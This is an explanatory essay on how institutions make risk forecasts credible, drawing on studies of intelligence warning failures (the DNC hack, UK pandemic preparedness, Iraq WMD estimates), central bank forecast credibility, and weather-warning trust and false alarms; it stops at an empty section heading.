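# How institutions can make risk forecasts credible and act on early warnings

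## What an early warning is and where it can fail

An early warning is notice of a coming harm that reaches someone in time to act on it. Governments keep permanent staff to provide such warnings. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning (a post that existed from 1978 to 2011), the British Cabinet Office's assessments staff, and NATO's Intelligence Warning System. The study of warning goes back to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) recounts that American officials wanted never to suffer such a surprise again. For decades scholars wrote mostly about military attacks, but they now also study warnings of epidemics, financial collapse and floods.

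People who try to foresee harm fail in two ways. Sometimes they are wrong, and sometimes they are right and nobody acts in time.

### The basic terms

Suppose analysts in a small country watch a larger neighbour build up its army. A forecast states how likely a defined event is within a defined time, such as "there is a 30 per cent chance that the neighbour invades before the end of June." A warning is a forecast of harm given to someone who could act on it, in time to act. The analysts issue a warning if they take that forecast to the defence minister in March, when she can still call up reserves. Strategic warning is early, broad notice that a kind of danger is growing, such as a paper on the neighbour's rearmament written two years earlier. Tactical warning is late, specific notice of who, where, when or how, such as a report that tanks will cross the northern bridge on Thursday night.

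Credibility is the weight a listener gives a forecast when forming a view, which can differ from the weight it deserves. If a minister thinks the chance of invasion is 5 per cent, hears a forecast of 30 per cent and moves to 10, she has given the forecast only a little weight. Trust is a general willingness to rely on a source, based on its perceived competence and integrity. The minister might read whatever a service sends her because its staff have been honest with her before. A false alarm is a warning with no event after it, such as a warning of a June invasion that does not happen. A miss is an event with no warning before it, such as an invasion nobody told her to expect.

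Practitioners disagree about several of these terms. Proctor would drop "strategic" and "tactical" because agencies define them in contradictory ways, but the two terms still mark a real difference in what a recipient can do. The political scientist Erik Dahl argues that detailed tactical warning lets governments stop attacks. Proctor (2025) reviews a book of case studies in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* and finds that the cases generally support Dahl, but that strategic warning can also help by preparing governments to act. Strategic warning about hostile business acquisitions had led one government to write a law, which gave officials the power to step in when tactical warning came that a Russia-connected firm was buying a particular company, Bergen AS.

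Many warning analysts see their job as identifying what is possible, while other analysts look for what is most likely. A one-in-ten chance of invasion can justify a warning, even though no invasion will follow nine times out of ten.

### From a sign to an action

To respond to a danger, people have to notice the first sign of it, judge what it means, pass the judgment on, believe it, decide what to do and then do it. Ikani's detailed reconstruction of the Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, shows each step.

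In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers gained access to the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, and to a security camera in its corridor. They told the US National Security Agency in 2015, and American analysts correctly attributed the intrusions at the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Up to that point everything had worked. That summer the warning went to a busy FBI agent, who called the DNC switchboard in September and asked for the cybersecurity team. The DNC had no such team, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. The employee who eventually spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a short memo that conveyed little alarm. A second, stronger warning also failed to reach the party's leaders. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published about 20,000 emails. In August the CIA briefed the White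 House, where officials took the warning seriously and debated what to do but, in the judgment of a Senate committee, never truly acted on it.

The more steps a warning must pass through, the more likely it is to fail. If each of the six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about half of all warnings would lead to action (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Warnings can also come too late. Ikani draws on the political scientist James Wirtz's idea that, after a critical point, a warning becomes less and less useful, even if it reaches the right person, because defences take time to mobilise. The last-minute messages about Pearl Harbor, for example, arrived on the morning of the attack.

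Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, editors of the book Proctor reviews, classify warning failures by who failed. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to communicate it. In a Type B failure, it does both, but policymakers do not act. Israel's failure before the 1973 Yom Kippur War was close to a pure Type B. Its leaders had warning but hesitated to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might itself push Egypt and Syria towards war.

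The two types help assign responsibility, but they are coarse. The DNC case begins as Type A, a label that groups analysts who knew the culprit a year ahead with analysts who saw nothing. The border between the types is also disputed. Henry Kissinger reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Most of the literature that Proctor surveys would support his view that a warning succeeds only if it persuades. Grønning and Stenslie, however, imply that the service's duty to persuade has limits.

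### Ikani's degrees of success

Ikani replaces a pass-or-fail judgement with five grades on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers how accurately and how early analysts understand the threat. The process dimension covers how well the warning gets through the organisation, and the political dimension covers how receptive decision makers are.

| Grade | Analytical | Process | Political |
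|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Analysts judge the threat accurately | They communicate it effectively to decision makers | Decision makers accept the warning and consider action, with time to avert, mitigate or deter |
| Near success | Nearly complete warning, minor errors | Minor delays, still time to act | Slight ambiguity, effective options remain |
| Moderate success/failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion cuts response time and options | Bias narrows the options, some action follows |
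| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action, through bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Decision makers do not hear in time to act | They do not understand, have no options or cannot agree |

A minister who weighs a warning and rejects it on its merits has still been receptive. A warning can also be a full success even if the harm happens. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because Washington's own leaders understood and accepted them. In the DNC case, she gives full success for analysis, significant failure for process, and the middle grade for politics. The grades are her own reading of 23 public records across three cases, and another reader could grade a case one step higher or lower.

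### The United Kingdom before COVID-19

British officials had noticed the danger of a coronavirus. In January 2016, after South Korea had an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, the government's Chief Medical Officer, Davies (2016), commissioned a one-day exercise on how the health system would cope with such an outbreak at home. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) records that day. Another copy, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), lists 12 key actions, including an options plan for quarantine versus self-isolation and a plan for sampling the community for infection.

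Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. More than 950 people spent three days on an imagined influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and killed 200,000 to 400,000. Public Health England's published report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), called the command structures a sound basis for a response but judged plans and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans named organisations that no longer existed. The scenario opened in week seven and covered only the treatment and escalation phases, so participants did not rehearse detection or assessment.

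Ikani draws on both exercise reports, the government's 2011 influenza strategy and a leaked 2018 national risk assessment. That assessment gave pandemic influenza the highest impact score, 5 out of 5, and newly identified infectious diseases a 3. Influenza has a shorter contagious period and spreads less without symptoms, and antiviral drugs for it already existed, so a plan built on it suited the coronavirus badly. She rates the analysis a significant failure. Officials had looked at the right family of virus in Alice, four years before the pandemic, but they went wrong at the second step, in how much weight they gave it. Hallett (2024), the Inquiry's chair, concluded in her first findings, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and had learned too little from its exercises.

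Ikani gives process the lowest grade, complete failure. She relies on a 2021 report by two House of Commons committees and on evidence to the Inquiry, which describe scientific advice without clear structure, poor sharing of information between government bodies (a problem already identified in Cygnus) and groupthink about a managed spread of the virus. Later findings make that grade look too harsh, and by Ikani's own definitions the process seems closer to a significant failure. In her *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, Hallett found that the government's scientific advisory group gave "high-quality advice at extreme pace", and that all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case, in which up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus. But the process still had serious failures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes misleading assurances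 from the health department about readiness, and too little testing to show how far the virus had spread.

She finds a significant failure on the political dimension. Ministers worried about the economy and how the public would take restrictions, and the Commons committees found that the short-term demands of government repeatedly took priority over long-term preparedness. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". Advisory restrictions came on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Modelling presented to the Inquiry suggests that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

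The autumn of 2020 shows the difference between the dimensions more clearly than the spring does. By then scientists understood the virus, data arrived faster, and advisers had predicted a second wave for months. But the UK government imposed weak restrictions in England, which went into a second lockdown on 5 November. Scottish ministers quickly brought in strict local measures, cases rose more gradually, and Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The two nations differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that better analysis alone would not have fixed the spring response.

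### Why hindsight misleads

People who grade a warning afterwards know what happened, and this can make the outcome seem more likely than it would have seemed beforehand, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an unfamiliar historical episode, told some of them how it had turned out, and asked how likely each outcome had been beforehand. Those who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely, even when he had made it up. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered, and were largely unaware of having done so.

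In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter called the signs that point to a coming event signals, and the irrelevant or contradictory signs around them noise. American officials had broken Japan's diplomatic code and held plenty of signals in 1941, but they also held evidence that pointed to Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union. By her account, they had enough relevant material but far too much irrelevant material, and the difference between the two became obvious only after the attack.

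Exercise Alice looks like a signal today for the same reason. In 2016 it was one exercise among several, in a health department that had recently postponed Cygnus to deal with Ebola and had influenza at the top of its risk register. A fair examiner has to judge officials by what they could have known at the time. Hallett's criticism of February 2020 meets that standard because it starts from when scientists learned that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. The 23,000 deaths measure the harm done by delay, but they are little help in judging what a minister should have seen.

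In a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous and that busy leaders read it through what they already believe. Leaders are therefore responsible for the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect the intelligence. Every remedy also has a drawback. An official devil's advocate turns into a ritual that people learn to ignore, and analysts who warn on weaker evidence will miss less but raise more false alarms.

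False alarms can far outnumber correct warnings when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tense months, 10 end in an attack. Analysts who flag 90 per cent of those 10 months and 10 per cent of the others will issue 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. If they demand stronger evidence and flag only 60 per cent and 2 per cent, false alarms fall to about 20, but the analysts miss four attacks instead of one. Changing the threshold for issuing a warning reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only better evidence or better judgment can reduce both.

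Betts's argument that failures will happen is persuasive, but it doesn't excuse any particular failure, and he expected reform to help at the margin. The argument also doesn't apply to much of the warning chain. Institutions don't need foresight to update a plan that names defunct organisations, to give a party headquarters someone who can take a call from the FBI, or to decide in advance how a quarantine would work. Governments can also prepare for being wrong by holding reserves that are useful whatever the danger turns out to be.

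### Warnings that prevent the harm

If the minister with the threatening neighbour believes her analysts and calls up the reserves, and the neighbour therefore decides not to invade, the record will show a warning and no invasion, just as it would after a false alarm. Ikani quotes the warning specialist Mary McCarthy: "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". Successes are also less visible than failures and often stay classified, so failures are overrepresented in the published record. A plain count of hits and false alarms will therefore undervalue a service whose warnings people heed.

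A poor forecaster can use the same fact as an excuse, since anybody can claim that a harm that never came would have come if nobody had acted. Distinguishing a warning that prevented harm from one that was wrong takes evidence from outside the forecaster's record, such as the neighbour's captured war plans or what happened in a similar place where nobody acted. Often there is no such evidence. According to an item-by-item reply on the Exercise Alice actions, among the documents of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials wrote protocols after the exercise and used them in August 2018, when they successfully managed the case of a traveller who had brought MERS into the country. Nobody can now establish whether the disease would have spread without those protocols.

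## How errors and false alarms change belief in the next forecast

After a wrong forecast, an institution usually has to issue another one soon, often about the same danger. People remember the error and may give the next forecast less weight than it deserves. Economists have measured this effect closely because central banks publish inflation forecasts every quarter, and anyone can check them a few months later.

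### The update rate

The update rate is how far a person moves towards an expert's forecast after hearing it, as a share of the initial gap between their forecasts. The minister who moved from 5 per cent to 10 after hearing a forecast of 30 closed 5 points of a 25-point gap, so her update rate was 20 per cent. A rate of 0 per cent would mean she had ignored the forecast, and 100 per cent that she had adopted it.

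To judge whether a rate is too low, one needs a benchmark. McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, take theirs from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining an existing belief with new evidence:

u = β / (α + β)

Here u is the ideal update rate, β is the precision of the bank's forecasts and α is the precision of the listener's own. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so halving the typical error makes a forecaster four times as precise. Suppose a listener's inflation forecasts typically miss by 2 percentage points and the bank's by 1. Then α is 1/4, β is 1, and the listener should move 80 per cent of the way towards the bank's forecast. If the bank's typical error grows to 2 points, β falls to 1/4 and the ideal rate drops to 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the bank's forecasts aren't too high or too low on average and that its errors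 are unrelated to the listener's.

### When the errors come

McMahon and Rholes recruited Americans online for a forecasting task that paid more for accurate forecasts. Participants watched twelve quarters of a simulated central bank's inflation forecasts appear one by one, each next to the inflation that followed. They then forecast inflation for the next quarter and gave a range to show how sure they were. After seeing the bank's forecast for that quarter, they could revise their own.

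In one part of the study, 516 people each saw three histories of forecast errors, in varying order. McMahon and Rholes based the histories on the Bank of England's record from 2010 to 2012, when its average yearly error fell from 110 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 34. All three had the same average error, 83 basis points, and differed only in the timing of the errors.

| When the large errors came | Average error, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Update rate | A listener who expects 2% and hears 4% moves to |
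|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 171 | 65 | 13 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Spread evenly | 83 | 83 | 83 | 59% | 3.2% |
| Late | 13 | 65 | 171 | 11% | 2.2% |

Chance could explain the difference between the first two rates, but not the drop to 11 per cent. The same pattern appeared when the bank's errors ran in the opposite direction, and when participants forecast average inflation over three years.

McMahon and Rholes also estimated how much weight participants gave to each past quarter when judging the bank's accuracy. If participants had weighted all quarters equally, the latest four would have made up 33 per cent of their judgment. They made up about 68 per cent when the bank's forecasts had been getting more accurate, and about 98 per cent when they had been getting less accurate. In a summary for policymakers, McMahon and Rholes call this recency bias and conclude that credibility recovers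 more slowly than it disappears.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. No participant saw one bank lose its credibility and then regain it. The bank with the terrible first year ended with an update rate of 64 per cent, not far below the 71 per cent that other participants gave a bank with tiny errors throughout, so two better years had restored most of its credibility. There is stronger evidence that a good record from a few years ago gives almost no protection after a bad year.

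"Bias" may also be too harsh a word, because McMahon and Rholes set up the next quarter so that the bank's error would be roughly as large as in its most recent year, and participants who expected a bad run to continue were right. In the late errors, the bank had also kept forecasting too little inflation, which is a good reason to doubt it when it forecasts a fall. McMahon and Rholes report that their results broadly hold when they allow for one-sided errors like these, and they take no position on why participants behaved as they did. Their benchmark measures precision by the average size of the errors. If it used squared errors, as the variance does, both uneven histories would count as worse than the even one, but they would be about equally bad, so the contrast between early and late errors would stand.

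Steady errors did much less harm. Other participants saw banks whose average error stayed the same for three years, at one of five levels.

| Steady average error (basis points) | 13 | 36 | 60 | 83 | 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update rate | 71% | 58% | 58% | 60% | 47% |

A bank whose forecasts always missed by 171 basis points kept four times the influence of one whose errors had only recently grown that large, even though the first bank's average error was twice as large. As errors grew, participants reduced the weight they gave a bank's forecast far more gradually than the formula predicts. The clearest departure from the formula was for the most accurate banks, which got less weight than they deserved. Participants in this part of the study also overlooked how sure they were of their own forecasts (α). Those who were less sure should have relied more on the bank's forecast, but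 they moved no further toward it than confident participants did.

Professional investors seem to react similarly, though less abruptly. McMahon and Rholes studied how yields on British government bonds moved in the 24 hours around 72 Bank of England inflation reports from 1997 to 2015. Yields moved more when the Bank's recent forecasts had been better than usual. For one-year bonds, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance after one good quarter but was clear after three. The study is observational and adjusts for economic conditions, but periods of good forecasting may differ from others in ways it misses.

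Lost credibility can cause further forecast errors when the outcome depends on what people believe. In McMahon and Rholes's simulations of an economy after a sudden rise in costs, the central bank's inflation forecast is wrong, so households give its later forecasts less weight. Inflation then stays high for longer than the bank expected, and its forecast is wrong again. The same could happen with an epidemic forecast that people need to heed, but not with a forecast of a hurricane's path, which doesn't depend on whether people trust the forecaster.

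### What a written explanation restores

McMahon and Rholes then tested whether a bank could regain credibility by adding a short written statement to its forecast. They used the history with the late errors, where credibility had collapsed. One group read only a general description of what the central bank does and a reminder that forecasts are never perfect. The other five groups also read an admission that the bank had forecast too little inflation over the past year, along with its best guess that inflation would now fall. Four of these five groups were also given a cause, either a pandemic that had lasted longer than expected or the bank's own mistake of keeping interest rates too low for too long. These four were also told that the bank had been either more or less accurate than other forecasters.

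| What the statement added to the general description | Gain in update rate over the general description alone |
|---|---|
| Admission and outlook only | 30 points |
| Outside cause, more accurate than others | 28 points |
| Outside cause, less accurate than others | 23 points |
| Own mistake, more accurate than others | 21 points |
| Own mistake, less accurate than others | 21 points |

All five statements led to a higher update rate than the general description, but the standard errors, at about 8 points, are too large to rank them. Both statements that admitted to a worse record than other forecasters raised the update rate by more than 20 points. This doesn't support McMahon and Rholes's claim, in their introduction, that such an admission cancels the benefit of explaining. Blaming the pandemic did not work clearly better than taking the blame.

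If a listener expects 2 per cent and hears a forecast of 4, a gain of 30 points would move their expectation a further 0.6 of a point towards the forecast. The gain over saying nothing is probably smaller, because people who read the general description moved less than people who read no statement. All five successful statements combined an admission with a forecast in words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the admission from that of stating the forecast plainly. It does suggest that generic statements about uncertainty won't restore an institution's credibility after a year of poor forecasts.

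### Being wrong and changing the forecast

Forecasters sometimes stick to a forecast they no longer believe because they fear that changing it will look bad. In October 2016, forecasters predicted destructive winds in western Washington State for Saturday the 15th. By late Friday they could see the danger was shrinking but did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country attacked the forecast as grossly exaggerated. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) uses this case to introduce experiments on whether forecasters are right to worry about changing a forecast.

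She ran the first three with the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, and were supposed to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost 2 points for each closure and 6 for leaving a school open on a day with heavy snow. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. In the main trials, half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right and half were off by two inches. Independently of accuracy, half repeated Monday's forecast and half changed it.

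| Experiment | Participants | Trust lost when the forecast was wrong | Trust lost when it changed | Trust when it changed and was right | Trust when it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The last two columns show the choice that forecasters faced before the windstorm. Participants placed more trust in a forecaster who changed the forecast and was right than in one who kept it and was wrong, though in the third experiment the difference could be due to chance. Changing the forecast reduced trust most in that experiment, perhaps because every change there crossed the six-inch threshold, so Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts implied opposite decisions.

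Participants also sensibly treated the newer forecast mostly as a replacement for the older one. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by only 0.11. They also took a change in the forecast as a sign of uncertainty, which was sensible too. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23 per cent of the time if the forecast had changed and 9 per cent if it had not.

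In a fourth experiment, Burgeno gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15 per cent, while each extra inch of change between the two forecasts lowered those odds by about 7 per cent. She suspects that changes helped because the forecasts for this storm mostly rose and the snowfall then tended to confirm the rise. Changes may therefore not build trust in general, but error was worse for trust than change in all four experiments.

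Half of the students in the fourth experiment also saw the chance of six inches or more of snow. Their odds of giving a lower trust rating were about 20 per cent lower, and they made better closure decisions. Seeing the chance only slightly reduced the effect of each error on trust. An extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 14 per cent for these students and by 17 per cent for the others. In the first experiment, stated chances brought no benefit. They ranged from 30 to 60 per cent, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance. In the fourth, the chances roughly matched how often heavy snow fell. Burgeno thinks this is why the results differ, although she did not test reliable and unreliable chances side by side.

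These were students playing for small sums, and their trust changed by less than half a point on a six-point scale. People care more about advice on a dangerous disease. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) gave 300 people in Canada and the United States short summaries of COVID-19 guidance in October 2020. Some summaries stressed how the advice had changed, for example that officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them. In others, the advice had stayed the same. People who read about the changes rated the expertise of public health authorities about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the other readers did. They also rated the authorities' trustworthiness 0.3 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

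When advice on masks is reversed, readers also learn that the first advice was wrong, so the trust they lose reflects the error as well as the change. Burgeno found that changes reduce trust only a little, but participants in that study saw the revisions before the outcome, while there was still time to use them.

In a second study, with 1,399 people, Gretton and colleagues had some participants read a message before the summaries. It explained that scientific knowledge evolves and that officials rely on the best evidence available, and it described the situation from an official's point of view. Stressing change again harmed judgments of the authorities and lowered people's intentions to protect themselves, but only among those who had not read the message. An institution can easily apply this by telling people, when it first gives advice, that the advice will probably change and why.

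### False alarms

Officials who issue warnings worry that the public will stop responding after false alarms, and some experiments support this concern. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust* (Burgeno, 2019) describes a driving simulation in which people trusted warnings of icy roads less when the system needed less evidence to issue one. It also cites a study in which women who imagined a false positive on a breast cancer test said they would be more likely to delay their next mammogram.

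In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer aid that sometimes recommended salt when no frost followed. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the chance of frost to the forecast improved compliance, and Burgeno notes that it preserved trust better than reducing the number of false alarms did.

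About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where more of the earlier warnings had been false. After adjustment for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

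Surveys give a less consistent picture. Ripberger and colleagues, in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. People's beliefs about accuracy partly matched the actual local record. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), they found that a county's actual share of false alarms was linked neither to what residents believed it to be nor to whether they took protective action. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), also found that the actual share did not predict what people believed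 it to be, but people were less likely to take protective action where it was higher.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people learn after a warning. A participant in a laboratory sees the outcome of every warning at once and pays for each wasted load of salt. A resident may never find out whether a tornado touched down five miles away, and if she learns that one did, she may count the warning as correct. The studies also measure different things, since Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and much of the survey evidence relies on what people say they did or would do. False alarms are not randomly distributed across counties either, so places with many of them may differ in housing or in the time of day when tornadoes strike, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. People who have lived through many warnings may also remember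 more false alarms and be better prepared, which could explain the odd result that Lim and her co-authors found.

The casualty figures deserve the most weight because they measure the harm that warnings exist to prevent, and they suggest that false alarms do cause deaths. This doesn't justify warning less, because Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice before a tornado prevents about as many deaths as false alarms cause. A service that only raised its threshold for warning would therefore lose about as many lives through shorter notice as it saved through fewer false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn's results also weigh against warning less, since small cuts in the rate of false alarms did little to improve compliance. An intelligence service should be careful about applying these numbers to its own warnings, which may go to a few officials who remember each one. Those conditions are closer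 to a laboratory experiment than to tornado warnings issued to a whole county.

### Measuring belief and behaviour

To find out whether an error has hurt them, institutions usually ask how much people trust them. The answers can mislead, because trust, belief and action do not always change together. Burgeno's participants trusted a changed forecast a little less but acted more cautiously on it. When Gretton and colleagues stressed changes in guidance in their first study, Canadians' intention to download a contact-tracing app fell from 3.2 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, but Americans' did not fall. Vaccination intentions did not change in either country, but most participants already planned to be vaccinated, which left little room for an effect.

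A service can easily measure belief in its forecasts if it plans ahead. An analyst can ask the minister to estimate the chance of invasion before a briefing, and ask again afterwards. Over a series of briefings, the differences between her answers give an update rate, which the service can compare before and after a false alarm. Gretton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rafkin and colleagues that used a similar measure. People who had read contradictory statements about the coronavirus from President Trump revised their own estimates of deaths less when they saw official projections.

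The rate cannot be calculated if the minister already agrees with the analysts, because there is no gap to close. If the gap is tiny, a small revision produces a very large rate, so McMahon and Rholes capped the most extreme 5 per cent of values at each end. A single listener's rate will also vary widely from one briefing to the next. A service should not aim for the highest possible rate, since the bank that missed by 171 basis points every year still moved its listeners almost halfway. The rate should rise and fall with accuracy, so the service also has to track the accuracy of its own forecasts.

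Institutions should record whether the minister called up reserves, asked for options or did nothing, separately from her estimate of the risk. If her estimate rises from 5 to 25 per cent after a forecast and she still does nothing, she has believed the forecast, and more work on credibility is unlikely to help.

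## How to investigate and admit a failed forecast

McMahon and Rholes found that a specific explanation seems to restore more credibility after a bad forecast than general remarks about uncertainty. An institution has to find out what went wrong before it can give such an explanation.

Suppose the analysts in the small country tell their minister in March that there is an 80 per cent chance of invasion by the end of June, and no invasion comes. Their service should first preserve the exact wording of the forecast, the reports behind it and the reports that analysts rejected. People's memories change once they know the outcome, so documents show what people thought in March more reliably than interviews do. The service then has to ask whether the reasoning was bad or the analysts were unlucky, because events that a good forecaster puts at 80 per cent still fail to happen one time in five.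 It also has to distinguish what the analysts wrote from what the minister told parliament. If it announces reforms before it knows the cause, it may fix the wrong problem. Once it knows the cause, it can publish its findings, change its practice and, a year or two later, report on whether the change worked.

The British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons is a good model for the early steps. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review after its chairman, started from the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which coordinates intelligence advice for the British government. The review's five members, all senior public figures, asked the agencies for all the underlying intelligence, including what analysts had rejected, and checked whether the JIC had evaluated it properly. They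 collected policy papers to see how the government had used the assessments. Where they knew the outcome, they compared the assessments with it.

### What the agencies claimed about Iraq

In October 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They wrote it in about three weeks, although such estimates normally take months. After the invasion in March 2003, a team of investigators called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons.

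| What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile plants |
| Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
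| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the range limits set by the United Nations | Correct |

The agencies had expressed moderate confidence in their judgment about the nuclear programme and high confidence that Saddam Hussein had kept stocks of banned weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it did not find the evidence compelling.

President George W. Bush appointed a commission to investigate. In its letter to him, the WMD Commission (2005) said the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons. It blamed poor collection of information, serious errors in analysis, and the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis depended on assumptions.

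### Bad reasoning and bad luck

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces part of the error to an earlier one and rejects bad luck as the explanation. In November 1990, American analysts expected Iraq to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone thought. That mistake shaped their work for the next decade. They assumed that Iraq was still hiding weapons, which was reasonable given its record, but the assumption gradually hardened until they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had none.

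An argument over aluminium tubes shows how this affected their reasoning. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and most agencies concluded that it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They therefore treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so hardly any finding could have changed their minds.

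The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes the Commission's finding that the agencies based their conclusion about biological weapons "almost exclusively" on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. Serious doubts about him emerged inside the agencies after they published the estimate, but nobody told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations. Powell showed the Security Council illustrations of the mobile laboratories that Curveball had described. The speech also included information from another source whom officials had formally discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports from a source who proved to be lying, so analysts went on using them.

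The president's daily briefings made the evidence look stronger than it was. They were short, their headlines presented claims as certain, and several articles in a row could repeat one source's claims and seem to confirm them independently.

The Commission tried not to judge analysts by hindsight. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, or for failing to discover a secret that perhaps six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew. Saddam had destroyed his weapons in 1991 but kept up a bluff, mainly to deter Iran, and his own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that he had none. The Commission did blame analysts for never considering that he might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. In twelve years they had not produced a single paper on that possibility.

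### How the caveats disappeared

British analysts knew their evidence was weak. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) judged that Iraq had a chemical weapons programme, "although there is very little intelligence relating to it". On 9 September it wrote that chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. On 24 September the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, in which it told the public that Iraqi forces could deploy them within 45 minutes of a decision to do so. The Committee of Privy Counsellors later printed the JIC's assessments in columns beside the dossier and the prime minister's statement to Parliament, so readers can see where each qualification was dropped. The Privy Counsellors concluded that the JIC should not have included the 45-minute report without stating what the report was believed to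 refer to.

*How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust* (Gaskarth, 2020) contrasts how officials and Prime Minister Tony Blair described the same intelligence. Officials considered it "sporadic and patchy", but Blair wrote in his foreword to the dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

The same thing happened in Washington. On 4 October 2002 the American agencies released an unclassified paper stating that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, a later and much longer British investigation under Sir John Chilcot. The classified estimate had presented this as a judgment, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the agencies for dropping phrases such as "we judge" from the public version. An investigator who reads only the final classified paper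 will miss such omissions, so the record has to include every version up to the speech.

### Whether better methods would have given the right answer

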